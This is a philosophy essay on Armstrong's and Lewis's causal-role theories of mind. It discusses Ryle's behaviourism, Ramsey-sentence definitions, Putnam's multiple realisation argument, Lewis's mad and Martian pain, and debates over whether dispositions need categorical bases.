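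Armstrong treated such opinions as evidence. In *Epistemological Foundations for a Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1973), he argued that bedrock common sense and the sciences are the most reliable foundations for a philosophy. Fisher traces Armstrong's interest in causation partly to conversations with Martin between 1956 and about 1962. At that time Armstrong thought of perceiving as acquiring beliefs about one's surroundings, and Martin pointed out that it is not enough for the impression to match the world. Suppose someone hallucinates a clock showing ten past four while such a clock happens to stand in front of them. They don't see the clock, because it did not cause the impression. If the concept of seeing includes a cause, it is not strange to suppose that the concepts of believing and wanting do too.

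Armstrong also thought behaviourists went wrong because they concentrate on other people's minds, where behaviour is the evidence, and then substitute the evidence for the mind itself. They would have to abandon their whole programme to accept mental states that lie behind behaviour and give rise to it. The dualist H. D. Lewis (not the functionalist David Lewis) quotes this explanation in *Some Recent Objections to Dualism*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives.

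Ryle replied that "because" has a second, non-causal sense, as when we say that a man boasts because he is vain. Donald Davidson's work suggests a way to test this reply. Suppose a man wants lunch and also wants to avoid a visitor, and going to the pub would achieve both. If he goes only because he wants lunch, then on Armstrong's view the desire for lunch caused him to go and the other desire did not. Ryle could try to capture the difference with a conditional, such as that the man would have stayed at home if the pub had stopped serving food. But this conditional may be false, because without the prospect of lunch he might have started to think about the visitor and gone anyway. Even so, he actually went only because he wanted lunch. Conditionals therefore face the same problem with motives as they did with the packed cup, and a causal account avoids it. This seems to me a better reason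 to accept step 6 than anything in the argument about the rubber band.

### Fisher on theoretical economy

Fisher thinks that Armstrong's stronger case rests on theoretical economy. Smart confined inner states to sensations to keep their number down, in the spirit of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Armstrong replied that the razor limits the number of *kinds* of thing in a theory, not the number of things of each kind. Once Place and Smart accept inner mental states for sensations, their theory already includes that kind of thing. Treating beliefs and desires as inner states too adds no new kind, and it gives one account of the whole mind instead of two.

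Armstrong then compared theories by how much they explain and how many basic assumptions they need. A theory of mind should explain what makes two minds distinct, what unites the mental states of one person, and why mental states depend on something that has them. If mental states are brain states, two people's thoughts are distinct because they occur in different brains, and no special principle is needed to tell them apart. Fisher calls this a "serviceability" argument, which treats a hypothesis's economy and fruitfulness as reasons to think it true.

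The reply to Place and Smart seems right that they could no longer object to inner states of belief as an extravagance, but it does not show that such states exist. Someone who accepts one planet beyond Neptune does not add a new kind of thing by positing another, but would still need evidence for the second. The main positive reason for believing in inner states of belief remains how well they explain what people do. The economy argument has less force against Ryle, who admitted that his treatment of sensations failed but did not replace it with an inner state of the kind that Place and Smart accepted.

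### "Apt for bringing about behaviour"

The word "apt" in Armstrong's definition allows for mental states that never produce the behaviour. A desire to shout is still a desire if a stronger desire for quiet prevents the shout. In what Armstrong called a secondary part of the definition, some mental states are apt for being brought about by certain stimuli, as a red ball typically causes the perception of a red ball. He wrote that, "sacrificing all accuracy for brevity", we can say that the mind is the cause of behaviour, not behaviour itself.

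Perception is a difficult case for Armstrong's definition of a mental state as one apt for bringing about behaviour. A baby who sees that one block is green and another is blue may do nothing about it. Armstrong said that the baby is now *in a position* to sort the blocks if it wants to. He compared perceiving to acquiring a key, which someone may need to open a door but may never use. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, argues that Armstrong abandons his definition by making this comparison, because a state that only makes behaviour possible is not apt for bringing it about.

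Godfrey-Smith thinks belief fits the definition even less well. Two people may both believe that Baltimore is in Maryland yet answer a question about it differently on a million-dollar quiz show, because one suspects a trick or fears that the money would be corrupting. What a belief makes someone do depends on everything else they believe and want, and Godfrey-Smith denies that each belief has even a typical effect that other states sometimes interfere with.

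Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had raised the same problem for behaviourists. Geach's example was Samuel Johnson, who did penance by standing bareheaded in Uttoxeter market-place. If Johnson was waiting for a threatened shower to fall on him, he was acting on the belief that it would rain, but no onlooker could tell this without knowing that he wanted to do penance. Armstrong's definition has the same difficulty because it borrows so much from behaviourism.

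The objection does more damage to step 6 than to step 7. Mellor's belief that the pub is open makes him go there only if he also wants lunch, but it can still be one of the causes of his going, just as a key is one of the causes of a door's opening. The objection defeats the attempt to define each belief separately by the behaviour it tends to produce. Godfrey-Smith prefers a model that Frank Ramsey put forward in 1926, in which people's actions depend on how likely they think various outcomes are and how much they value them. On this model, behaviour reveals a whole profile of beliefs and desires. Armstrong himself moved in this direction in 1973, when he took up another of Ramsey's ideas and described beliefs as a map by which we steer. David Lewis dealt with the same problem by defining mental terms together instead of one at a time.

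### From an inner cause to the brain

None of the seven steps mentions the brain. Step 3 requires a non-dispositional state but leaves open what sort. Mellor points out that, even if every disposition needs a non-dispositional basis, the basis of a belief could be a kind of sensation, or some other property that physics and chemistry cannot define. Wright likewise held that a non-material basis would satisfy logic. Someone who thinks an immaterial soul moves the body could accept the whole argument and conclude that beliefs are states of the soul.

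Armstrong deliberately defined mental states in "topic-neutral" terms, which don't say whether they are physical. He defined a mental state as something in a person, "whatever it may turn out to be", that certain stimuli cause and that in turn causes certain responses. He thought Descartes's dualism was coherent, though scientifically implausible. In the 1993 preface he wrote that if he became convinced that materialism was incompatible with the existence of minds, he would reluctantly become a dualist, because he was surer of pains and beliefs than of materialism.

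To reach the brain, he added an empirical premise:

8. The inner states that bring about the relevant behaviour are in fact physico-chemical states of the brain.
9. So mental states are physico-chemical states of the brain.

Armstrong compared this with the history of the gene. Biologists first thought of a gene as whatever factor in an organism produces hereditary characteristics. They later discovered that DNA does this, and so identified the gene with DNA. The earlier concept described what a gene does without specifying what it is made of. Armstrong thought that identifying mental states with brain states was "nearly as good a bet".

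Armstrong's general reason for the bet was that the success of physics gave him inductive grounds for expecting psychology to reduce to it one day. Fisher notes that these grounds do not favour Armstrong over Ryle, since a behaviourist can be a materialist too. Armstrong's more specific reason came from physiology, which traces the route from stimulus to response through the central nervous system. Light can make someone believe that it is day only by affecting the eyes, then the optic nerves and then the brain. Responses also depend on the body, since, as Mellor puts it, nobody can bend a spoon without moving a muscle.

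Mellor distinguishes two claims in step 8, that the states are physical and that they are states of a *part* of the person. We identify the heart as what pumps the blood, but vibrations of the whole body could have done the pumping. Similarly, beliefs could have been physical states of the whole person. We have plenty of evidence that the brain is the part that matters, but we needed investigation to find this out.

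Mellor accepts that beliefs depend causally on the brain but still rejects step 9. He thinks that beliefs are states of people, whereas the states Armstrong had in mind are states of brain cells. He argues for this from Armstrong's own demand for truthmakers. Whatever makes a statement true should guarantee its truth. But whether a given brain state amounts to the belief that the pub is open depends on what it would cause, which depends on the other brain states that accompany it. Mellor concludes that being in that state does not guarantee having the belief, and that only the believing itself can make it true that someone believes the pub is open.

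Armstrong could answer that the truthmaker includes not just a single brain state but also the other states and perhaps the laws of nature. This would meet Mellor's point about the accompanying states, though Mellor also denies that truths about the brain entail truths about belief, even given the laws. Also, if all of this is needed to make the statement true, it is less clear that the belief is the single inner state Armstrong took it to be.

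H. D. Lewis objects to step 8 from the opposite direction. In the Gifford Archives lecture he argues that people do not need science to find out what their mental states are like, because they are aware of this simply in having them. Armstrong admitted that his account of mental concepts would be untenable if introspection could not be mistaken. He held that being aware of a pain is a second mental state, produced when one part of the brain scans another, so either state could in principle occur without the other. Lewis denies that there is a second state. Someone in pain may describe it badly or be wrong about its cause, but does not need to inspect it to find out that it hurts.

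Lewis is persuasive about pain, although knowing that something hurts is not the same as knowing that the pain isn't a brain process. His objection is much weaker when applied to belief. Richard Rorty observed, in a discussion of Armstrong that Lewis quotes, that what people later do can give us sufficient reason to overrule what they said they believed.

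## Lewis's argument and the functionalism that followed

Fisher recounts that David Lewis arrived at nearly the same view of the mind as Armstrong, independently and at almost the same time. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) began with what words for experiences mean, rather than with the nature of dispositions, and added a claim about how much physics can explain. Smart had defended the identity theory mainly because it was simpler than dualism. His defence allowed materialists to accept the theory, but Lewis wanted to show that they had to.

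### The combination lock

Lewis's model is a cylindrical combination lock for a bicycle chain. People who use these locks know that setting the combination typically unlocks them, and that an unlocked one typically opens when someone pulls it gently. Those causes and effects define being unlocked. Someone who takes the lock apart may find a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open at a gentle pull. The alignment of the slots therefore has exactly the causes and effects that define being unlocked, so Lewis concluded that, for these locks, being unlocked is the same state as having the slots aligned.

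Lewis thought that "unlocked" and "having its slots in line" pick out the same state of a bicycle lock, the first by what the state does and the second by describing it in detail. He thought this was possible even though the expressions differ in meaning and most cyclists have never heard of the slots.

The argument about experiences has the same shape:

1. What makes an experience the kind of experience it is is its causal role, its typical causes and effects.
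2. Every physical event that has an explanation has a purely physical one.
3. The effects that define an experience include behaviour, and behaviour is or involves physical events.
4. So whatever has the causal role of an experience is physical.
5. So every experience is a physical state.

Steps 1 and 2 are Lewis's two premises. He added that the physical states are almost certainly neural, since nobody has any idea what other physical states could play these roles.

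Step 1 does not presuppose materialism. Someone who thinks that experiences are "pulsations of ectoplasm" can accept it, as long as the pulsations make people wince and cry out. But it excludes epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces non-physical experiences which have no physical effects. Lewis allowed that such things might exist, but denied that they could be what people call experiences. An epiphenomenalist might reply that if a non-physical experience always accompanies a certain brain state, it has as good a claim as the brain state to be the cause of the wince. Lewis answered that the "power on" light on a machine doesn't make the motor run, even if it is on whenever the current flows.

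A dualist who thinks that non-physical experiences move the body will reject step 2. Lewis called this dualism "a worthy opponent" because it risks refutation by science, and he expected physical explanation to eventually make it unbelievable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* entry, it isn't clear that anyone can argue for step 2 without Smart's appeal to simplicity. That seems right, because physiologists have not traced every human movement to its physical causes, and anyone confident that they will never need a soul to explain one is relying partly on a preference for the simpler theory. So Lewis's argument still appeals to simplicity, but at a different point from Smart's.

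### "A pure disposition is a fictitious entity"

Lewis thought that step 1 also rules out behaviourism about experiences, because "a pure disposition is a fictitious entity". A pure disposition would consist only in truths about what a thing would do, with no underlying state of the thing. Lewis held that words which seem to name such dispositions are "syncategorematic", meaning they help to make up sentences without naming anything. In "for the children's sake", for example, "sake" names nothing. A word for a pure disposition would likewise only help to state a lawlike regularity, such as that sugar dissolves in water.

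Ryle could have agreed with this, since he too denied that disposition statements report a state. Lewis used the point against behaviourists, arguing that if pain were a pure disposition, "pain" would name nothing, and so pain couldn't cause anyone to cry out.

Armstrong thought that Ryle had misunderstood dispositions, and he needed the rubber band example and the demand for truthmakers to show it. Lewis could leave Ryle's account of dispositions unchallenged and deny only that experiences are dispositions of that kind. But his argument won't persuade a behaviourist who is willing to deny that pain causes a cry in the way a stone causes a window to break. Lewis did not claim to prove step 1, but defended it on the grounds that it keeps what is true in behaviourism and avoids behaviourism's difficulties.

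Lewis's 1966 argument also covers less of the mind than Armstrong's, because it concerns only experiences. Lewis noted that a dispositional analysis of other mental states is compatible with any theory of mind and body. Someone could therefore accept that a pain is a neural state and still hold, with Ryle, that understanding a proof consists in what a person can and would do with it. Place held a similar position.

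Lewis's advice for these other states was to redefine any supposed pure disposition as a state with a causal role, which he thought was "probably good analytic strategy". He cited Quine, who treated the dispositions worth keeping as "built-in, enduring structural traits". Understanding a proof would then be the state that studying the proof typically produces and that typically leads people to notice gaps in it, answer objections and adapt it to new cases.

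Redefining "understanding" in Lewis's way carries a risk that Ryle's account does not. If noticing gaps, answering objections and adapting the proof turned out to depend on separate brain states, with no single state behind all three, the redefined word might name nothing. Ryle's inference ticket would still be valid, because someone who did one of these things could still be relied on to do the others.

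### Three improvements on behaviourism

Like the behaviourists, Lewis held that an experience and its manifestations are connected in meaning, but he claimed that his explanation of this connection improved on theirs in three ways.

Experiences become real things with causes and effects. A burn causes pain and the pain causes a cry, as people ordinarily suppose.

Lewis could also define experiences in terms of one another. A behaviourist might define the belief that it will rain as a disposition to take an umbrella, given a desire to stay dry. But the desire to stay dry is itself a disposition to take an umbrella, given a belief that it will rain, so the definitions are circular. Behaviourists can mention one mental state in defining another only if they can eventually eliminate it. Lewis did not need to, for reasons he worked out fully in 1972. He thought this freedom was crucial for introspection,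 because an experience typically causes a further experience of being aware of it.

Finally, a definition by causal role has to fit only the typical cases. A behaviourist, who holds that there is nothing to pain beyond its occasions and manifestations, must find conditions that hold in every case of pain and in no other. Lewis remarked that it is usually easy to find conditions that are almost right, and that the hard part is handling a few exceptions. He thought no behaviourist could cover some of these, such as a lifelong perfect actor or total paralytic. If "pain" instead names the state that *typically* causes cries, that state can sometimes occur without causing one. Similarly, a bicycle lock whose slots are in line is unlocked even if rust has jammed it shut, because it is in the state that typically lets it open. On this kind of definition, the glass cup in its packing is fragile because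 it is in the state that typically leads to breaking.

This last improvement depends on the first. The state can be present without its manifestations only because it is something distinct from them.

### Defining several terms at once

If pain and anxiety are each defined partly in terms of the other, it is hard to see how anyone could learn what either word means. Lewis found the solution in the work of Frank Ramsey, who had shown how to restate a scientific theory without its special vocabulary. In a letter of May 1967, Lewis asked Smart whether he had noticed that their translations of mental sentences were "Ramsey sentences". In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) developed the idea into a general method, which he introduced with a detective story.

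A detective explains the death of Mr Body to everyone in the drawing room of a country house. X, Y and Z conspired to kill him. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. On Tuesday night Y planted a time bomb in the attic, and about fifteen minutes later X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. Nobody in the room has heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but everyone can follow because each of the three has a part in the story. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. This identification follows from what the names mean and what the three people did, not from a decision to keep the number of suspects down.

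Stated generally, the method has four steps:

1. Write the whole theory as one sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], in which t₁ to tₙ are the new terms and listeners already understand every other word.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives T[x₁, …, xₙ].
3. Say that exactly one series of things x₁, …, xₙ satisfies T[x₁, …, xₙ]. (The Ramsey sentence itself says only that at least one does.)
4. Define t₁ as the first thing in that series, t₂ as the second, and so on.

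The definitions contain only words that listeners already understood, so they aren't circular. The theory doesn't have to be perfectly true. If the detective says 11:17 when Y went up to the attic at 11:37, "Y" still names Peacock, because the story is nearly true of her. If the story isn't nearly true of anyone, the names refer to no one. In 1972 Lewis thought they also refer to no one if two different trios fit the story equally well, but in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he preferred to say that it may be indeterminate whom they refer to.

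Lewis applied the method to the mind by treating common-sense psychology as the theory. It consists of platitudes about what mental states do, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. According to a typical platitude, someone in a certain combination of mental states who receives a certain stimulus tends to go into certain other mental states and behave in certain ways. Lewis required only that most of the platitudes be true. The mental words are the theory's new terms, and the rest of its vocabulary describes stimuli, bodily responses and causal relations.

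Lewis knew that nobody had ever introduced mental words in this way. He took the idea from Wilfrid Sellars's story about our "Rylean ancestors", who talked only about outward things until a genius proposed inner states to explain behaviour. Lewis called the story a myth, but a good one if mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He admitted that he hadn't tested this hypothesis, but he offered one piece of evidence for it. Platitudes about pain sound true by definition, which is why so many philosophers found behaviourism plausible. The myth explains why they sound that way, because if "pain" is a term from the genius's theory, then either most of the platitudes are true or there is no such thing as pain. A follower of Ryle could explain the same facts more simply: behaviourism was plausible because it was correct.

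Lewis also used the method to give a new account of the law-like propositions that Ryle found in explanations by motive. He asked how facts about someone's present state of mind could explain behaviour without any law to connect the two, and answered that those facts already imply the laws. Someone can have a desire only if some state has the causal role of desire, and a state can have that role only if laws connect it with behaviour. So "he boasted because he wanted admiration" involves a law, as Ryle said, but it also describes a present state of the man.

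### A theory with two mental states

Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, works through the method with a theory that he cheerfully calls moronic. It has two mental states, one input and one output:

*Sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes both anxiety and saying "ouch".*

Putting variables in place of the mental words gives:

*Sitting on a tack causes x, and x causes both y and saying "ouch".*

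On Lewis's version, pain is then the first state, and anxiety the second, in the only pair of states that makes this true. Suppose physiologists discover that sitting on a tack causes a neural state N₁, that N₁ causes both another neural state N₂ and saying "ouch", and that no other pair of states fits. Then pain is N₁ and anxiety is N₂. The definition of pain includes anxiety only as the variable "y", so nobody has to understand "anxiety" first.

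A behaviourist can say that someone who sits on a tack says "ouch", but not that *there are* an x and a y between the tack and the "ouch", because that would mean the person has inner states with causes and effects. Block points out that functionalists can describe the mind in non-mental words only by referring to the states that realize it, which "would not have delighted behaviorists". Anxiety is an even harder case for behaviourists, because in this theory it has no effect on behaviour, so there is no disposition to behave that they could identify it with.

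Adding another output gives the behaviourist only limited help. Suppose anxiety makes people pace up and down. In Ann, sitting on a tack causes pain, the pain causes anxiety and the anxiety causes pacing. In Bob, the tack separately causes two states, one that makes him say "ouch" and another that makes him pace. The expanded theory is true of Ann and false of Bob, yet both say "ouch" and pace whenever they sit on a tack. A drug that blocks the state behind the "ouch" would stop Ann pacing but not Bob, so a behaviourist could use it to tell them apart. Lewis would take their different reactions to the drug as evidence of how their inner states are connected, whereas the behaviourist would take the reactions themselves to be the difference between Ann and Bob.

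The toy theory contains too few claims to define pain. A tack also causes an impulse in a nerve of the thigh, which in turn causes the "ouch" and a faster heartbeat. The impulse and the heartbeat therefore fit the theory as well as N₁ and N₂ do. Lewis relied on the large number of real platitudes to single out one set of states.

A theory can also include too much detail. Block and the philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that one person says "damn" on stubbing a toe while another says "darn". If the theory includes this difference, the two people's pains have different roles. So do their desires to avoid pain and the beliefs that interact with those desires, and so on, until the two people share almost no mental states. The problem is more serious for what Block calls psychofunctionalism, which takes its definitions from scientific psychology, than for Lewis, because the common-sense platitudes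 he relies on don't include who says "darn".

### Putnam's octopus

Hilary Putnam came to functionalism from the theory of computing. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis, not as an account of what "pain" means. His model was a probabilistic automaton, an abstract machine defined by a table. For each state and each sensory input, the table gives the probability of every next state and every output, without specifying what the states are made of.

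Block's example of such a table describes a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The machine starts in state S₁. If it receives a 1 in S₁, it emits "odd" and goes into S₂. If it receives a 1 in S₂, it emits "even" and goes back to S₁. Being in S₁ consists only of having these relations to inputs, outputs and S₂, so engineers could build the machine from gears or from transistors. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, meaning that different physical states can play the same role in different systems.

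Putnam used multiple realisation against the identity theory. If pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, that state must occur in every creature in pain and in no creature that isn't. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, as would any extraterrestrials that can feel pain. Putnam granted that this was possible, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and have almost the same structure. But the identity theorist also has to find such a brain state for hunger and every other psychological state. One psychological state that mammals and octopuses share, but that has a different physical basis in each, would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one.

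Putnam's conclusion depends on how finely one describes the states. Human hunger affects what people remember, plan and say, and octopus hunger presumably does much less of this, so the two have the same role only in outline. Putnam allowed for this by requiring similarity only "within wide and ill defined limits". An identity theorist could likewise require only a rough physical similarity between the two brains. But that similarity would have to extend to creatures whose chemistry nobody has yet seen, whereas we recognise hunger partly by a rough similarity of role. We would have no reason to call an animal hungry if its behaviour wasn't directed at getting food and didn't change once it had eaten.

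### The occupant or the role

Lewis had already qualified his claim about the bicycle lock with the words "for these locks". An electronic lock on a hotel door has no slotted discs, so its unlocked state is some state of its circuits. Lewis likewise allowed that pain might be one neural state in people and another in octopuses, and that it might differ from one person to the next. Block compares "pain", as Lewis used it, to "the winning number", which refers to 17 in one lottery and 596 in another.

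Functionalists disagree about what pain is. Armstrong and Lewis identified it with the state that occupies pain's causal role, which in humans is a neural state. Putnam and many later functionalists identify it with the property of being in some state that occupies the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Functionalism* (2004) calls these positions realizer functionalism and role functionalism. Philosophers disagree in the same way about whether fragility is its basis or the property of having such a basis.

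Lewis believed in both the state and the property. In 1966 he distinguished an experience from the attribute of *having* that experience, which is the attribute of being in whatever state occupies the experience's role. His example was that blue was the colour of his socks, but to say that something is the colour of his socks is not to say that it is blue. He was not pleased with the distinction, and in a letter that Fisher quotes he called it a "purely logical sort of dualism". He said that by the time he had finished that part of the paper he felt like "turning nominalist for life", which would mean giving up belief in attributes altogether.

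Block therefore thinks that Lewis's disagreement with Putnam is partly about terminology, since Lewis was a functionalist about having pain and an identity theorist about pain. But if pain is the occupant, then a person and an octopus that are both in pain may not be in the same mental state, and many philosophers became functionalists in order to say that they are. If pain is instead the role property, it is less clear that pain makes anyone wince, because the neural state seems to cause the wincing by itself.

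### Mad pain and Martian pain

In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis tested his theory on two imaginary sufferers. The madman feels pain as other people do, but it has the wrong causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach brings it on, and it turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no wish to be rid of it. The Martian hates pain and tries to avoid it just as we do, but he has no neurons. When someone pinches his skin, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid.

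Lewis thought that both cases are possible. If pain is simply a certain neural state, the madman can be in pain but the Martian can't. If it is simply whatever state plays the role of pain in the individual, the reverse is true. Lewis therefore defined pain relative to a population. The madman and the Martian are both in pain because each is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in his own population, which is human beings for the madman and Martians for the Martian.

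This requires a way to choose the population, since the madman also belongs to the population of people who are mad in his way. Lewis gave four criteria. The population should preferably be ours, should include the individual in question, should preferably be one in which that individual is not exceptional, and should be a natural kind, such as a species. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, notes that the Martian meets all but the first criterion and the madman all but the third. A mad Martian would meet only the second and fourth, so these two must be enough.

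All four criteria concern the individual's relations to others, and Schwitzgebel brings out how odd this is. Suppose a man is in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. On Lewis's account he is in pain. If someone kills everyone else, he is no longer exceptional, and his pain seems to stop without any change in him. Lewis could reply that the population includes the dead, so a massacre wouldn't change what is typical of human beings. But even if no sudden change were possible, it is hard to believe that whether a man is in agony depends partly on what goes on in the brains of people he has never met.

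The idea is easier to accept for belief and desire. Lewis had earlier asked how to work out what a man called Karl believes and wants from the physical facts about Karl. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he decided that this was the wrong question unless Karl is the only one of his kind. On his later view, a state that typically leads human beings to try to get something is a desire for that thing, even in someone it never moves to act. Ryle judged the drunk chess player by that player's other moves, whereas Lewis would also look at other people to find out what the state behind the move usually does.

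### What functionalism keeps from behaviourism

Armstrong wrote that any true theory of mind has "a debt to pay, and a peace to be made, with behaviourism", and Lewis quoted him with approval in 1994. On both men's accounts, nothing counts as pain unless it has some connection with the behaviour that people associate with pain. The connection can be loose, as in the case of the madman, whose pain has none of the usual effects on him and is connected to ordinary pain behaviour only through other people. But Lewis thought that in a strange enough case the state would no longer deserve the name "pain", and that the behaviourists had been right to this extent.

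Functionalists also keep the aim of defining mental words in non-mental vocabulary. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's definitions eliminate words for mental states but keep words for inputs and outputs, and that functionalists have usually wanted to describe these inputs and outputs in physical terms. This brings functionalists closer to Carnap than to Ryle, who saw no need to describe the clown's tripping as mere movement.

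It is also hard to describe behaviour without implying anything about the mind. Saying that a footballer passed to a team-mate implies something about what the player saw and wanted. Describing the exact motion of the player's foot would avoid this, but there are no common-sense platitudes about such motions. Lewis suggested an intermediate description, on which the player's body moved in such a way that, with a ball in front of it on a flat surface and a team-mate some distance away, the ball would have travelled to within the team-mate's reach. An ordinary spectator could recognise this description as correct, and it would also be true of a mindless machine that moved the same way.

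Lewis held that for a state to be pain and for it to feel painful are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pains cannot leave out the feeling. Critics replied that no amount of physics or psychology would tell someone who had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, what it tastes like. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, agreed that lessons would not help, but denied that the novice lacks any information. He held that knowing what Vegemite tastes like is a set of abilities, such as recognising the taste, imagining it and predicting whether one would want a second helping. Here Lewis returned to an idea of Ryle's, who had argued that much of what passes for knowledge of facts is really knowing how to do something.

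Behaviour also remains the main evidence for mental states. We judge whether an animal is thirsty by watching whether it looks for water and stops once it has drunk. Putnam called it a truism that similar behaviour in two systems gives us some reason to suspect similar organisation, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical detail. Ryle held that the behaviour and the dispositions behind it settle whether the animal is thirsty, whereas a functionalist treats them as evidence for a hypothesis about its inner organisation, which could be false.

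## Whether dispositions must have bases, and what does the causing

Armstrong and Lewis both thought that when a person acts on a belief, an inner state causes the action. For Armstrong this followed from his more general view that every disposition is a non-dispositional state of the thing that has it. Some critics reply that a thing can have a disposition without any underlying non-dispositional state, and they usually take their examples from physics. Others accept that there is always an underlying state but deny that the disposition is identical to it. If they are right, the disposition may not cause anything, which is awkward for anyone who thinks both that beliefs are dispositions and that beliefs cause actions.

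### Electric charge

A wine glass breaks because of the bonds between its molecules, and those bonds depend on attraction and repulsion between charged particles. Crane quotes a dictionary of physics that defines electric charge as the property of some elementary particles that "gives rise to an interaction between them". This definition describes charge by what charged things do, much as "fragile" describes a glass by what it would do if something struck it. Chemists could look for the state that makes the glass fragile, but physicists have found no further state of the electron that explains why it repels other electrons.

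Philosophers call a disposition "bare" if it has no basis distinct from itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual argument that bare dispositions exist:

1. The fundamental properties of particles, such as charge and spin, are dispositions.
2. In experiments, fundamental particles behave like points with no internal structure.
3. So they have no parts whose arrangement could be the basis of their dispositions.
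4. So their dispositions are bare.

If this is sound, Armstrong's claim that a non-dispositional state underlies every disposition is false of the particles that make up everything else.

Neil Williams replied that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because an electron without parts could still have some categorical property as a whole, and its charge could depend on that property. Physicists describe particles only by their dispositions because they can study a particle only by bombarding it and seeing how it reacts. Bucknell (2015), in *Dispositions*, agrees that the words physicists use for a property do not settle what the property is like.

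Williams may be right that electrons could have a categorical basis, but it is hard to see what would count as evidence for one. A hidden property of the electron would have no detectable effect except the repulsion it is supposed to explain. Ryle's complaint about hidden processes in wires is therefore a strong objection to hidden properties of electrons, though it was a weak one to the bonding in glass.

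### Properties as powers

In 1980 Sydney Shoemaker argued that any property is the property it is because of what it contributes to the causal powers of the things that have it. In *The Dispositional Essentialist View of Properties and Laws*, Chakravartty (2003) describes the general idea as the view that the dispositions a causal property confers on things make it the property it is, with nothing left over. Shoemaker thought of charge the way we might think of a bishop in chess. Someone who has learned how a bishop moves and captures has learned all there is to being a bishop, and it would be odd to ask what it is really like underneath.

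Mellor also rejects the demand for non-dispositional bases, and treats functionalism about the mind as Shoemaker's thesis applied to mental states. If causes and effects determine the identity of every property, then defining beliefs by their causes and effects does not make them less real than mass or charge.

A more moderate position accepts both dispositional and categorical properties. Ellis and Lierse (1994), in *Dispositional Essentialism*, complain of a "Victorian prejudice" that dispositions need decent categorical bases before anyone will take them seriously. They don't argue that all properties are dispositional, and they count spatial and temporal properties as exceptions.

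Simon Blackburn agreed that physicists never discover non-dispositional causes. Crane quotes his remark that "we can head towards the engine room, but we never get there". But Blackburn thought a world containing only dispositions was incoherent. Suppose "this is fragile" is true because the thing breaks in the nearest possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where something strikes it. If everything in those worlds is dispositional too, then what happens in them depends on what happens in still other worlds, and so on without end. Richard Holton answered in 1999 with a model of a purely dispositional world that is strange but consistent. Blackburn's puzzle also assumes that dispositions amount to conditionals, which the packed cup and similar cases give us separate reason to doubt.

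### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong did not think he could concede the point about electrons and keep the rest of his theory. He argued that if the fragility of a glass that never breaks is irreducible, then being fragile partly consists in standing in some relation to a breaking that never happens. He compared this with the view of Alexius Meinong, an Austrian philosopher who accepted objects that do not exist. Philosophers call the "aboutness" of thoughts intentionality, and thoughts can be about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Armstrong objected that irreducible dispositions would "put something like intentionality into the ultimate structure of the universe".

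Armstrong preferred to think of properties as "self-contained things, keeping themselves to themselves". On this view, a glass's categorical structure and the laws of nature together make it true that the glass is fragile. The structure has no essential connection with breaking, because the connection depends on the laws. If the laws had been different, glass with exactly this structure might have bounced.

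Toby Handfield objects that this only moves the difficulty. Armstrong thought a law was a real relation between properties, and a law connecting being struck with breaking has implications for glasses that nothing ever strikes. If fragility is objectionable because it concerns events that never happen, it is not clear why a law that concerns them is better.

Self-contained properties are also hard to identify. If charge is only contingently connected with attraction and repulsion, then charge and mass could have swapped all their effects, and we could not tell by experiment which of the two we were dealing with. Crane thinks that a property whose nature has nothing to do with what it does is far more mysterious than solubility or belief.

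C. B. Martin's answer to the Meinong comparison seems the best. He pointed out that the fragility is actual all along, even if the breaking never is. We have to mention a breaking to describe the fragility, but it does not follow that the fragility is a relation to a breaking. Similarly, a map of a planned railway is real even if nobody ever builds the line.

Place accepted the comparison with intentionality but drew the opposite conclusion. A person may intend to buy a coat without intending to buy any particular coat, and may never buy one. Likewise, a glass may be disposed to break without being disposed to break into any particular number of pieces, and may never break. In *Dispositions* (1998), Place credits John Burnheim with noticing that physical dispositions have these features, and concludes that intentionality is a mark of the dispositional, not the mental. If so, Armstrong was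 right that irreducible dispositions would bring intentionality into physics, but wrong to find this alarming.

### How much a theory of mind needs

If Armstrong is wrong, charge could be a bare disposition, and nothing further would explain why charged particles attract and repel one another. Physiologists could still give a good explanation of why a muscle contracted by saying that channels in a neuron's membrane opened, charged sodium ions rushed in, and the neuron fired. The opening of the channels is also a state we can describe without mentioning what the person believes or wants.

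This suggests a weaker requirement than Armstrong's. *Dispositions, states and causes* describes him as requiring that we be able to specify the basis in non-dispositional terms, and in particular without the terms that describe the disposition in question. A theory of mind needs only the second part. If we can describe the basis of someone's belief without mentioning the belief, then citing the basis tells us something new, even if the description uses many dispositional words like "charge" and "permeable".

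The argument from physics would not help someone who treats beliefs as bare dispositions, because it depends on the particles having no parts. People have parts, and damage to some of them takes away particular abilities, as when a stroke leaves someone unable to speak a language they have spoken all their life. According to Place, all contemporary writers on the subject agree that most, if not all, dispositions consist in or depend on the structure of the thing that has them. He mentions H. H. Price's 1953 suggestion that mental dispositions might be an exception, and reports Martin's recollection that Ryle thought much the same.

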